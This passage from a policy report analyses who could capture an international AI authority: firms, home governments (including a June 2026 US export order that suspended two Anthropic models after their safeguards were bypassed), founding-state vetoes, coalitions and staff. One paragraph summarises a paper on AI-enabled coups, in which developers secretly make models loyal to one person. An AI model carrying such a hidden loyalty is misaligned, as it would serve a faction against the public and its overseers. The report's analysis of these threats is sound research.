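The ratings assume that the firms' home governments neither help nor stop them.

| Firms | Motive | Leverage over an inspectorate | Leverage over a custodian | Most they could probably achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | High | Medium | Medium to high | Weaker hardware monitoring, or delay |
| Chipmakers | Medium | Low | High | Delay |
| Cloud operators | Medium | Medium | Medium | Steering against rival tenants |
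| Model developers | High | Medium, or high if the authority depends on one firm's models | High | Lenient thresholds, or steering |

Chip designers would be moderately well placed to capture an inspectorate, because it would need their knowledge of the chips but would not need to buy from them. They would have more leverage over a custodian the more new hardware it needed, though refusing to sell to it would hurt them badly.

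Model developers could gain the most influence over a custodian, because it would need people able to build models as strong as the best private ones. If it hired one company to build them, that company's engineers would understand the custodian's models better than its directors did. Takeover would still be difficult, because the custodian's member states, unlike the company, could send in police or troops.

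Developers would probably gain the most by influencing the authority's thresholds. The leading and trailing laboratories would disagree about the limit on large training runs, but most would prefer a narrow definition of forbidden research. An authority advised only by the companies' experts might accept that definition without realizing it had made a concession.

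## Would the firms or their home governments make the decisions?

The firms' ratings did not account for their home governments, but in June 2026 the American government took one of the world's strongest AI models off the market in a single evening. When a firm and its home government disagree, the government can usually stop the firm from serving a customer. Forcing the firm to do something it refuses to do is much harder. An AI authority that relied on American models would therefore have more to fear from a sudden loss of service than from secret orders to its supplier.

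### The order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that used it to find and fix software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

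Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another matter, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed a letter that required a license before any foreign national could use either model.

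The Commerce Department can use this kind of letter to tell a single company, in private, that it needs a license for a particular export. This one cited two provisions. One covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world.

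It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Fable's users send it a request over the internet and get an answer, without seeing its weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access. The government's best argument is that a rival could distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts software in machine-readable form, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

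The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards and mount cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details and said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws. The company later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* (2026).

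The order applied only to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed off worldwide for 18 days, until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

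According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had since trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. Anthropic had poor alternatives if these negotiations failed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it relied heavily on federal contracts, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government could buy models from Anthropic's rivals instead.

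The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI began with a small group whose names it had shared with officials (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary review of new models (S&P Global, 2026).

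### What a similar order would do to an authority

An AI authority would count as a foreign person under such an order. The export regulations apply that term to any entity not incorporated in the United States, and their full definition names international organizations. If an inspectorate had built its software around Fable, both its inspectors and its automated systems would have lost the model on the evening of June 12. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to look for every internal tool and automated system that sends requests to the models, and an authority would have to do the same in the middle of its inspections.

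If an inspectorate lost its main tool for eighteen days, a developer with 1,600 H100s could complete two runs at Scher and colleagues' upper limit, at the speeds they assume. The authority might still have a weaker model to use, since Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. But it would have to test the replacement beforehand, because if the model found no forbidden code, it would be hard to tell whether there was none or the model had missed it.

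Buying models from several rival companies would protect the authority against a biased supplier but not against Washington, which could send the same letter to OpenAI and Google. The authority would also need a model from another country. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws as Fable, so a foreign substitute might be good enough for some tasks. But American and Chinese officials would probably each object to the other country's model reading their own country's training code.

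The authority could also keep a copy of a model's weights on its own machines. The home government could then withhold newer versions but could not switch off the existing one. Transferring weights is much more clearly an export than answering questions over the internet, so the authority would need American permission first. Washington would probably hesitate, because it could never take the weights back.

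Switching off a model is a crude way to influence inspections because it would stop the authority from examining Chinese code as well as American code. An American government that wanted to protect one laboratory might also not want to spare all its rivals from inspection. The exemptions of June 26 suggest a more selective approach. Washington could license the model only for approved inspectors, or only for certain kinds of inspection, and describe each restriction as a security measure. The other members might have trouble proving that Washington was steering the inspections.

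A dispute unrelated to the authority could also hinder its work. Anthropic's new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and inspectors looking for hidden functions in training code would probably trigger it often. They could ask for an exemption, but the company might want the American government's approval before granting one.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

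A home government can also act against individual officials. On February 6, 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court, based in The Hague, tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, and the United States has never joined it. In the order, Trump accused the court of "illegal and unfounded actions" against the United States and Israel. The United States later imposed sanctions on four of the court's judges.

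In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped its services to the court. According to Techzine, Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. Both the report and the denial may be accurate, since the prosecutor could have lost his email while everyone else at the court kept theirs. It is still unclear who decided to disconnect him, and the American law and national security site Lawfare reasonably treats the case as an ambiguous precedent.

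The International Criminal Court is replacing Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. Washington was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole court, which could have cut it off from American technology, and the court decided not to take the risk. TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software* repeats Microsoft's denial but also describes the fear that American companies could flip a "kill switch" on their foreign customers.

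An AI authority would be open to similar pressure. The United States could impose sanctions on a Director-General who ordered an unwelcome inspection, and American banks, cloud companies and AI developers would have to stop serving that person. A treaty that protected the authority's buildings and computers from seizure would not by itself require a private company to keep providing a service. The authority could replace its email and office software within a year or so, as the court is doing, but a leading AI model would be much harder to replace.

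The United States would have less reason to sanction a body it belonged to, especially if it had a veto there. It would be more tempted to do so under the model treaty with a fifteen-seat council, where it would have no veto.

### What firms can refuse

Firms have often refused governments and sometimes changed their minds. The clearest refusal came a few months before the Fable order, when Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued instead of dropping its conditions and won at least one early ruling (Gold 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*).

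Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that Microsoft had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after The Guardian published allegations about an Israeli military unit. The American government did not stop the cutoff. Smith wrote that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides for itself what to sell.

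Nvidia has been more successful than most firms at changing its home government's policy. In April 2025, the United States stopped it from selling the H20, a weaker chip made for China. Jensen Huang lobbied Trump personally, and the government reversed the decision in July. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia lost many of its sales there.

These cases are a small sample, and an uneven one, because companies publicize their refusals and have good reason to hide the requests they accept. But they suggest that a home government would struggle to turn a supplier against an authority without the supplier's cooperation. An American official could order Anthropic to stop answering inspectors, but could not easily make its engineers train a model to overlook American violations. A single employee with a copy of that instruction could reveal it.

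Chinese firms would be less able to resist their government. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work, and companies cannot rely on independent courts to protect them if they refuse. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a share sale of about $35 billion by Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized the regulators in a speech shortly before. An authority that used Chinese models would have to assume that Beijing could influence them.

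Some scholars think states are losing power to markets and companies more generally. The British political economist Susan Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. Chesterman sees a similar shift in AI, where the companies he calls "silicon sovereigns" decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. He notes that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, states committed to obeying international law in their digital legislation but only called on companies to respect its principles.

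The Fable order is a good counterexample, though it also supports part of Chesterman's argument. The government decided who could use the model only after Anthropic had chosen to build and release it and a private company had found the flaw. An authority that tried to stop dangerous models before anyone trained them would still need the firms' knowledge, which a government that intervenes after release might not be able to supply.

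The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a better explanation of the June episode. They argue that governments use networks built by private companies as weapons, so the worldwide reach of a company like Anthropic makes its home government stronger. Reis (2025) draws on their work in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* to argue that states often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to restrain them. If so, an American government would protect its AI companies from inspectors for the same reason that it sometimes punishes them.

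### Offices and factions

At least three American departments have used separate powers against Anthropic or the court, and a new White House group may add to them.

| Office | What it has done | What it could do to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Led the response to Mythos; administers sanctions | Sanction officials, or trade inspections for economic concessions |
| Commerce | Signed the order on Fable and Mythos | Cut off American models and chips |
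| Defense | Labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Press military suppliers not to help |
| Super Intelligence Force | Considered requiring companies to report incidents | Control what the authority learns about American companies |

Bessent took charge of the response to Mythos largely because officials feared AI-powered attacks on the financial system. He also leads economic talks with China, so the Treasury also handles AI diplomacy. His Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, a vice premier who directs the office of the Communist Party's main economic policy commission. The two have bargained over tariffs, chips and rare earths since 2025, and the dialogue their governments agreed to in September adds AI to the agenda.

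The choice of negotiators may affect what an authority is allowed to do. Diplomats and national security officials led the first formal AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024. Trade negotiators, by contrast, are used to exchanging concessions and might give up a surprise inspection to get a lower tariff. Something similar may have happened with export controls. S&P Global reports that the Commerce Department has not added a foreign entity to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The gap began at about the time of the trade truce with China. That could be a coincidence, but the officials negotiating with Beijing may have restrained those who enforce the controls.

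Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force works mainly on rules for companies inside the United States, so its priorities may differ from the Treasury's. One American official might tell a member of the authority's council that Washington welcomed an inspection, while another might say that the company was too important to disturb.

American opponents of limits on AI have different reasons. Sacks and Vice President Vance worry that rules will slow the industry or protect the companies already ahead. Others favor strict limits on China but would never let foreigners inspect an American laboratory. National security officials were more worried about the models themselves, and Nolan describes their unease growing as Anthropic gave more companies access to Mythos. Some supporters of export controls also criticized the Fable order because it treated Canadians and Britons like everyone else. Kessler,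 whose bureau issued the order, told a Republican congressman that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

These groups' influence can change quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on certain model weights. The Trump administration abandoned them that May, but in June 2026 it went further than Biden's controls had, restricting access to two models whose weights had never left Anthropic. An authority that depended on American support would have to plan for the same government both loosening and tightening controls.

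Outsiders know much less about factions in Beijing, where officials rarely disagree in public. The Ministry of Commerce controls the rare-earth licenses, the Cyberspace Administration reviews AI services before their public release, and the Foreign Ministry handles most of the UN's work on AI. The planning and industry ministries want AI spread through the economy as quickly as possible, so they would probably resist low limits on training. The security services would be the most likely opponents of foreign inspectors. Xi Jinping can overrule all of them, so once he has decided, China's position should be more consistent than America's, but it would also depend heavily on him.

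### A small group around a leader

Very few people had to agree to the Fable order. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licenses, but Kessler told Congress that a letter like Lutnick's does not require their approval. This one had no interagency review. Kessler denied that it was "based on a phone call" and said the government had made its own assessment. Even so, a president and one loyal cabinet secretary could use the same procedure for worse reasons.

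A US president who wanted to protect a friend's AI company from the authority could have the Commerce Department restrict the inspectors' software, tell the intelligence agencies to share nothing about the company, and instruct the American delegate to veto any penalty. Officials would have some legal basis for each step. Members of Congress, judges and journalists might object, but usually only after the inspectors had lost several weeks. The president could thus block the authority, and perhaps steer it to some extent, without any visible break in constitutional government.

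*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, considers how a small group could go much further and use AI to seize a country. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers stalled, and members of parliament got past them to vote it down within hours. The paper warns that AI could make those people unnecessary. A leader could order AI systems built to obey him personally, a developer could secretly make a widely used model loyal to someone, or a small group could keep the strongest AI capabilities to itself. The paper recommends testing models for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no single group controls access to the most powerful ones.

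The argument depends on AI that can replace a large part of an army or a civil service, but armed forces usually take years to buy and test new equipment. Rival laboratories and governments would also have strong models, so a small group's advantage might last only a few months. A usurper would still need the public to pay taxes and other countries to trade. The proposed remedy, giving more people access to a dangerous model, makes the model easier to steal or misuse.

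Slow military purchasing is the strongest of these objections for now, but it would do little to stop someone from using a hidden loyalty to corrupt systems the army had already bought. The other objections are mostly reasons to think a lasting dictatorship is less likely, but a group that held power for only a few months could still do great damage to an international body.

The danger to an authority depends on what the group could command. If it seized power in Washington, it could paralyze a two-member council, or cut an inspectorate off from American sites and perhaps from American chips and software. A custodian with its main site in the United States would be in the worst position, because the group could capture its models and use them against opponents at home, including the officials and soldiers who might have stopped it.

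## Would the founding states keep control of it?

A government's power within the authority would depend on the votes and vetoes in its charter, which the founding states would write. Founders of earlier bodies who gave themselves a veto still have it, while those who relied on extra votes or reserved seats have gradually lost influence. The governments now working together on AI have not agreed on an institution. But the United States and China are the most likely to get a veto, because they are the two countries without which the authority would fail.

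### How earlier founders fared

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can each veto any substantive decision. Each can also block any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that would remove the veto. Smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, but they gave way. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, had told them that they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and had ripped up a copy of the draft to make his point.

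Other countries have since gained seats on the Council without weakening the veto. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified the change within two years. A resolution now needs nine votes instead of seven, so the permanent members need support from at least four elected members, up from two. Since 2022, the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of each veto. The debate may embarrass the country that cast the veto but does not overturn it.

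One founder did lose its seat in 1971, when the UN General Assembly gave China's place to the government in Beijing. Because the Assembly treated this as a question of which government represented China, it didn't need a Charter amendment, which the government in Taiwan could have vetoed.

The United States protected its veto over amendments to the IMF's charter by changing the share of votes needed to pass them. Amendments once required 80 percent, and the United States, which began with about a third of the votes, could block them alone. In 1978, as its share fell toward 20 percent, the members raised the threshold to 85 percent. The United States now has below 17 percent of the votes but can still block any amendment. Britain's share has fallen from roughly 15 percent to about 4 percent, too small to block anything by itself.

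Other members eventually won some concessions. Reforms agreed in 2010 moved about 6 percent of the Fund's quotas, which largely determine votes, toward emerging economies and ended the right of the five largest members to appoint their own directors. But the reforms needed 85 percent of the votes, and the U.S. Congress did not approve them until December 2015. By then China had led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender where China has about 26 percent of the votes and the most important decisions need 75 percent.

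The founders of the IAEA reserved seats on its Board of Governors for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but did not name those countries. Each year the outgoing Board decides which countries qualify. China took one of these seats in 1984, the year it joined. Politics also affects the choice. In 1977 South Africa lost its seat to Egypt, whose nuclear program was less advanced, because most governments wanted to isolate the apartheid regime. The reserved seats carry no veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against.

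An AI charter could reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI, and the United States and China would easily qualify today. But they would have to stay ahead to keep the seats, and the other members could outvote them. Both would probably refuse to join on those terms.

### What a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In the 1960s, the six members of the board of supervisors in Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them, so the member with 21 votes never affected the outcome. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf used this case to argue for a different measure of power, which counts how many winning coalitions would lose without each member.

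Suppose that an AI council has 100 votes, with 30 for each of two large members and 10 for each of four small ones, and that a decision needs 51. A large member is decisive when the others on its side have between 21 and 50 votes:

- without the other large member, it needs three or four small ones: 4 + 1 = 5 coalitions
- with the other large member, it is decisive if no more than two small ones join them: 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 coalitions

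That gives each large member 16 decisive positions. A small member is decisive only when the others on its side have exactly 50 votes, which takes one large member and two of the other three small ones. There are 2 × 3 = 6 such coalitions. The council therefore has 2 × 16 + 4 × 6 = 56 decisive positions, of which each large member has about 29% and each small one about 11%, close to their shares of the votes.

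If a decision needs 75 votes, nothing can pass without both large members, because if either is missing, the other five have only 70 votes. A large member is decisive when the other large member and at least two small ones agree, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 coalitions. A small member is decisive when both large members and exactly one other small one agree, which happens in 3. Across all members, there are 2 × 11 + 4 × 3 = 34 cases in which a member is decisive.

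| Votes needed | Large member's decisive positions | Small member's decisive positions | Can one large member block alone? | Can the two large members pass a decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 16 of 56 (29%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | No | Yes |
| 67 | 15 of 42 (36%) | 3 of 42 (7%) | No, it needs one small member | No, they need one small member |
| 75 | 11 of 34 (32%) | 3 of 34 (9%) | Yes | No, they need two small members |

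Banzhaf's measure rises only from 29 to 32 percent between the first row and the last, although the large member has gained a veto. The last two columns matter more for capture. With a threshold of 51 votes, two large members who always voted together would control the council. At 75, three small members voting together could stop the pair, but either large member could block any decision alone. A two-thirds majority avoids both extremes, though a large member would need only one reliable ally to block a decision.

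The measure also treats every coalition as equally likely, when in practice some are more likely than others. If two of the small members voted with the United States because they depended on it for chips, the American delegate would start with 50 votes instead of 30 and need only one more country to reach 51. The measure counts only formal votes, so it leaves out informal influence like the influence Washington had over the IMF's staff.

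### A council of two rivals

The Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' agreement is an extreme case, because only the United States and China would have votes at first. Neither could use it against the other, but the two could agree to exempt their own laboratories while policing everyone else's.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar bargain over nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The final treaty let countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, and required only the other parties to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The two rivals also cooperated to enforce it. In 1977, the Soviet Union told Washington about what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, which had not joined the treaty. Pressure from Western governments led South Africa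 to abandon the site. The superpowers' combined stock of warheads grew from under 40,000 in 1968 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

In return, the nuclear powers promised the other countries that they would work toward disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty was to run for 25 years before its parties decided whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so most of them evidently thought an unequal treaty was better than none.

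There are good reasons to give an AI authority to the same kind of pair. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute between them, so a rule that bound both would cover most of the danger. Two governments can also settle the details of an inspection more easily than 190 can, and each would have the expertise and motive to catch the other cheating. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors were stationed outside one in Utah. A world body would have had trouble getting either side to accept its staff on those terms.

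*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, warns that a US-China dialogue about strategic stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. It urges India to help define what counts as an AI "incident" or a dangerous "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the definitions themselves. It also concedes that competition between Washington and Beijing for markets may limit any collusion and give countries like India some leverage.

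How far the United States and China would collude probably depends on the subject. Neither could easily ignore a secret project in the other country that might produce a superintelligence, so each would want inspectors there even if it had privately promised otherwise. They could more safely agree on rules that hurt only outsiders. If the council forbade training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, American and Chinese companies would keep their lead, and Indian, French and Emirati developers could never catch up. Inspectors who strictly enforced that rule would be following the charter, even if the two governments had chosen the threshold partly to protect their own companies.

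A two-member council would also stop working when its members fell out, and a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could leave it unable to approve an inspection for months. Its members would need help from governments without a vote, such as Malaysia, the Netherlands and South Korea, which might cooperate less willingly with rules that Washington and Beijing had written for themselves.

### The United States–China dialogue

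The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 comes closest to such a council, but it has no power to make or enforce rules. It came with a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though Berkowitz pointed out at the time that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. By mid-November the channel was still not working, and officials relied on direct contact with their counterparts, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

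Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, were modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said beforehand that he hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The main reported result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as Bessent described it afterward, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said this would not affect the competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers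 few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

These promises do not limit training or let either country inspect the other, so they fall far short of joint control of an authority. But they show that the two governments can agree on a rule about AI without asking anyone else. Both also have an interest in protecting their officials from international bodies. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that covered the immunity of officials and criticized the International Criminal Court, according to Gurjit Singh's *Shenzhen APEC*. The United States and China might accept inspectors for the rest of the world more readily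 than inspectors who could accuse their own officials.

### China's organization

China has founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South and that its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

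WAICO's founding agreement describes the organization as independent, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO's stated aims concern cooperation and governance, and Xinhua mentions no power to inspect laboratories or punish violations. India has stayed out, which The Tribune attributes to mutual distrust with China.

WAICO could still help Beijing in negotiations over an authority. If a general conference gave each country one vote, as in the model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, China could arrive with partners who had already worked on a common position in Shanghai. Those partners would not have to follow China, though, and Indonesia and Kazakhstan also want American technology. If China disliked the authority's terms, it could leave and offer its partners models, training and a seat in Shanghai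 through WAICO. This would not help China enforce limits on anyone, but it could make leaving less isolating.

### The supply-chain group

The United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, in December 2025. On November 15, 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The signatories described the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and planned five working groups. They also repeated an earlier promise to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by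 WAM, the UAE's state news agency.

The wider group has more members than signed in San Francisco. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Argentina and the European Union were among those that joined in 2026, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the new declaration a week later.

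Pax Silica includes the American, Dutch, South Korean and Japanese governments, which control most of the steps in making advanced chips. Taiwan is the main chipmaking power missing from the November signatories. If an inspectorate reported a breach and called for an embargo, these governments would have to impose it, and they could coordinate through existing working groups. They could agree to enforce verdicts against China quickly and to question verdicts against one another. This would give them considerable power to steer an inspectorate even if they had no reserved seats on it. The danger is hard to avoid because Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would need a group much like this one.

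Washington would have by far the most influence in the group, but its partners have different interests. The Emirati and Qatari governments want American companies to build data centers in their countries. The day after he returned from Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ. If he meant it, the Gulf states would lose one of their main reasons to support American policy. China's foreign ministry has criticized closed and exclusive groups in AI, as VOA reports, and would certainly object if Pax Silica's members became the authority's enforcers.

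### The call from Finland and Norway

The leaders most openly in favor of a world body have the least of what it would need. On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a call for the control of the most advanced AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 first signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the UAE. They want three things:

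- mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluators
- common standards and shared reports of serious incidents
- a possible international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross certain thresholds

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were absent when the call was launched. By late November it had the support of 32 countries and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call is not binding and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds and the institution itself.

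Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws and threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His point about time is strong, but national laws would not bind companies in countries that chose not to enforce them.

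The signatories have the most leverage as customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members allow AI products into their markets only if the developers accept testing and independent audits. Companies would find a shared rule harder to avoid than a single country's, and the EU could enforce one without a new treaty. But the American government can retaliate with tariffs. The June order against Anthropic showed that it can also cut off foreign users in an evening, so countries that depend on American models would be taking a risk by imposing such a rule.

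### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on November 23, partly to bring in countries that had been left out. HeadTopics reports that organizers also expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a shared "risk management framework", with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said this would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

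Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed at the summit that small states should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign model in an emergency, and argued that buyers should be able to make this a condition of sale. Such a switch would protect a small state from a dangerous product but give it no influence over how the product was made. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, went further in a video message, saying he wanted companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter a market. Eighteen heads of state or government and eleven AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. They promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

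Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had never taken part in a discussion on AI. In an authority with a general conference, these countries would have most of the votes but few experts of their own. They could refuse to approve a charter that the two leading powers had written to suit themselves, and could also be the easiest members for a wealthy government or company to win over.

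### Rating the coalitions

The ratings treat each coalition as if its members acted together, which is a generous assumption for most of them.

| Coalition | Motive | Leverage | Most it could probably achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China together | High | High while they agree | Exempting themselves and steering enforcement against others |
| Pax Silica | Medium | High with the United States, medium without it | Steering an inspectorate's penalties |
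| WAICO | Medium | Low beyond China's own | Votes for China, or a rival forum |
| Finnish–Norwegian group | Low | Low, or medium if it restricts access to its markets | Shaping the charter |
| Bridgetown participants | Low | Low | Setting the agenda, or rejecting a charter |

The Finnish–Norwegian group has little motive to capture the authority. Most of its members have no leading AI companies to protect, and the members would gain more from an authority that worked than from one they controlled. This makes them good candidates to run it.

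Several governments have joined more than one coalition. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, joined Pax Silica and supported the Finnish–Norwegian call. The UAE, Singapore and Australia signed both the call and the San Francisco Declaration. A country with ties to every side could bargain with its vote when a council was closely divided, but it would also be an unreliable member of any bloc. Pax Silica's members could probably coordinate an embargo on China for a few months. Keeping thirty governments committed for ten years would be much harder, and Washington would have to offer them chips, security or money in return.

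## Could its own inspectors and technical staff capture it?

Whichever states held the majority, the authority's council would rely on its staff for information when it voted, so inspectors and analysts would have a lot of influence over individual cases. They would struggle to capture the authority for themselves, because they would command no police or troops and the member states could dismiss them. A government that placed its own people on the staff would have a better chance, and the history of the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq suggests how it might do this.

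### What the staff might want

Many people would join the technical secretariat because they thought advanced AI was dangerous. Someone who believes a forbidden training run could kill everyone has a reason to treat weak evidence as strong. Engineers hired from AI laboratories might lean the other way and see most of the rules as a nuisance.

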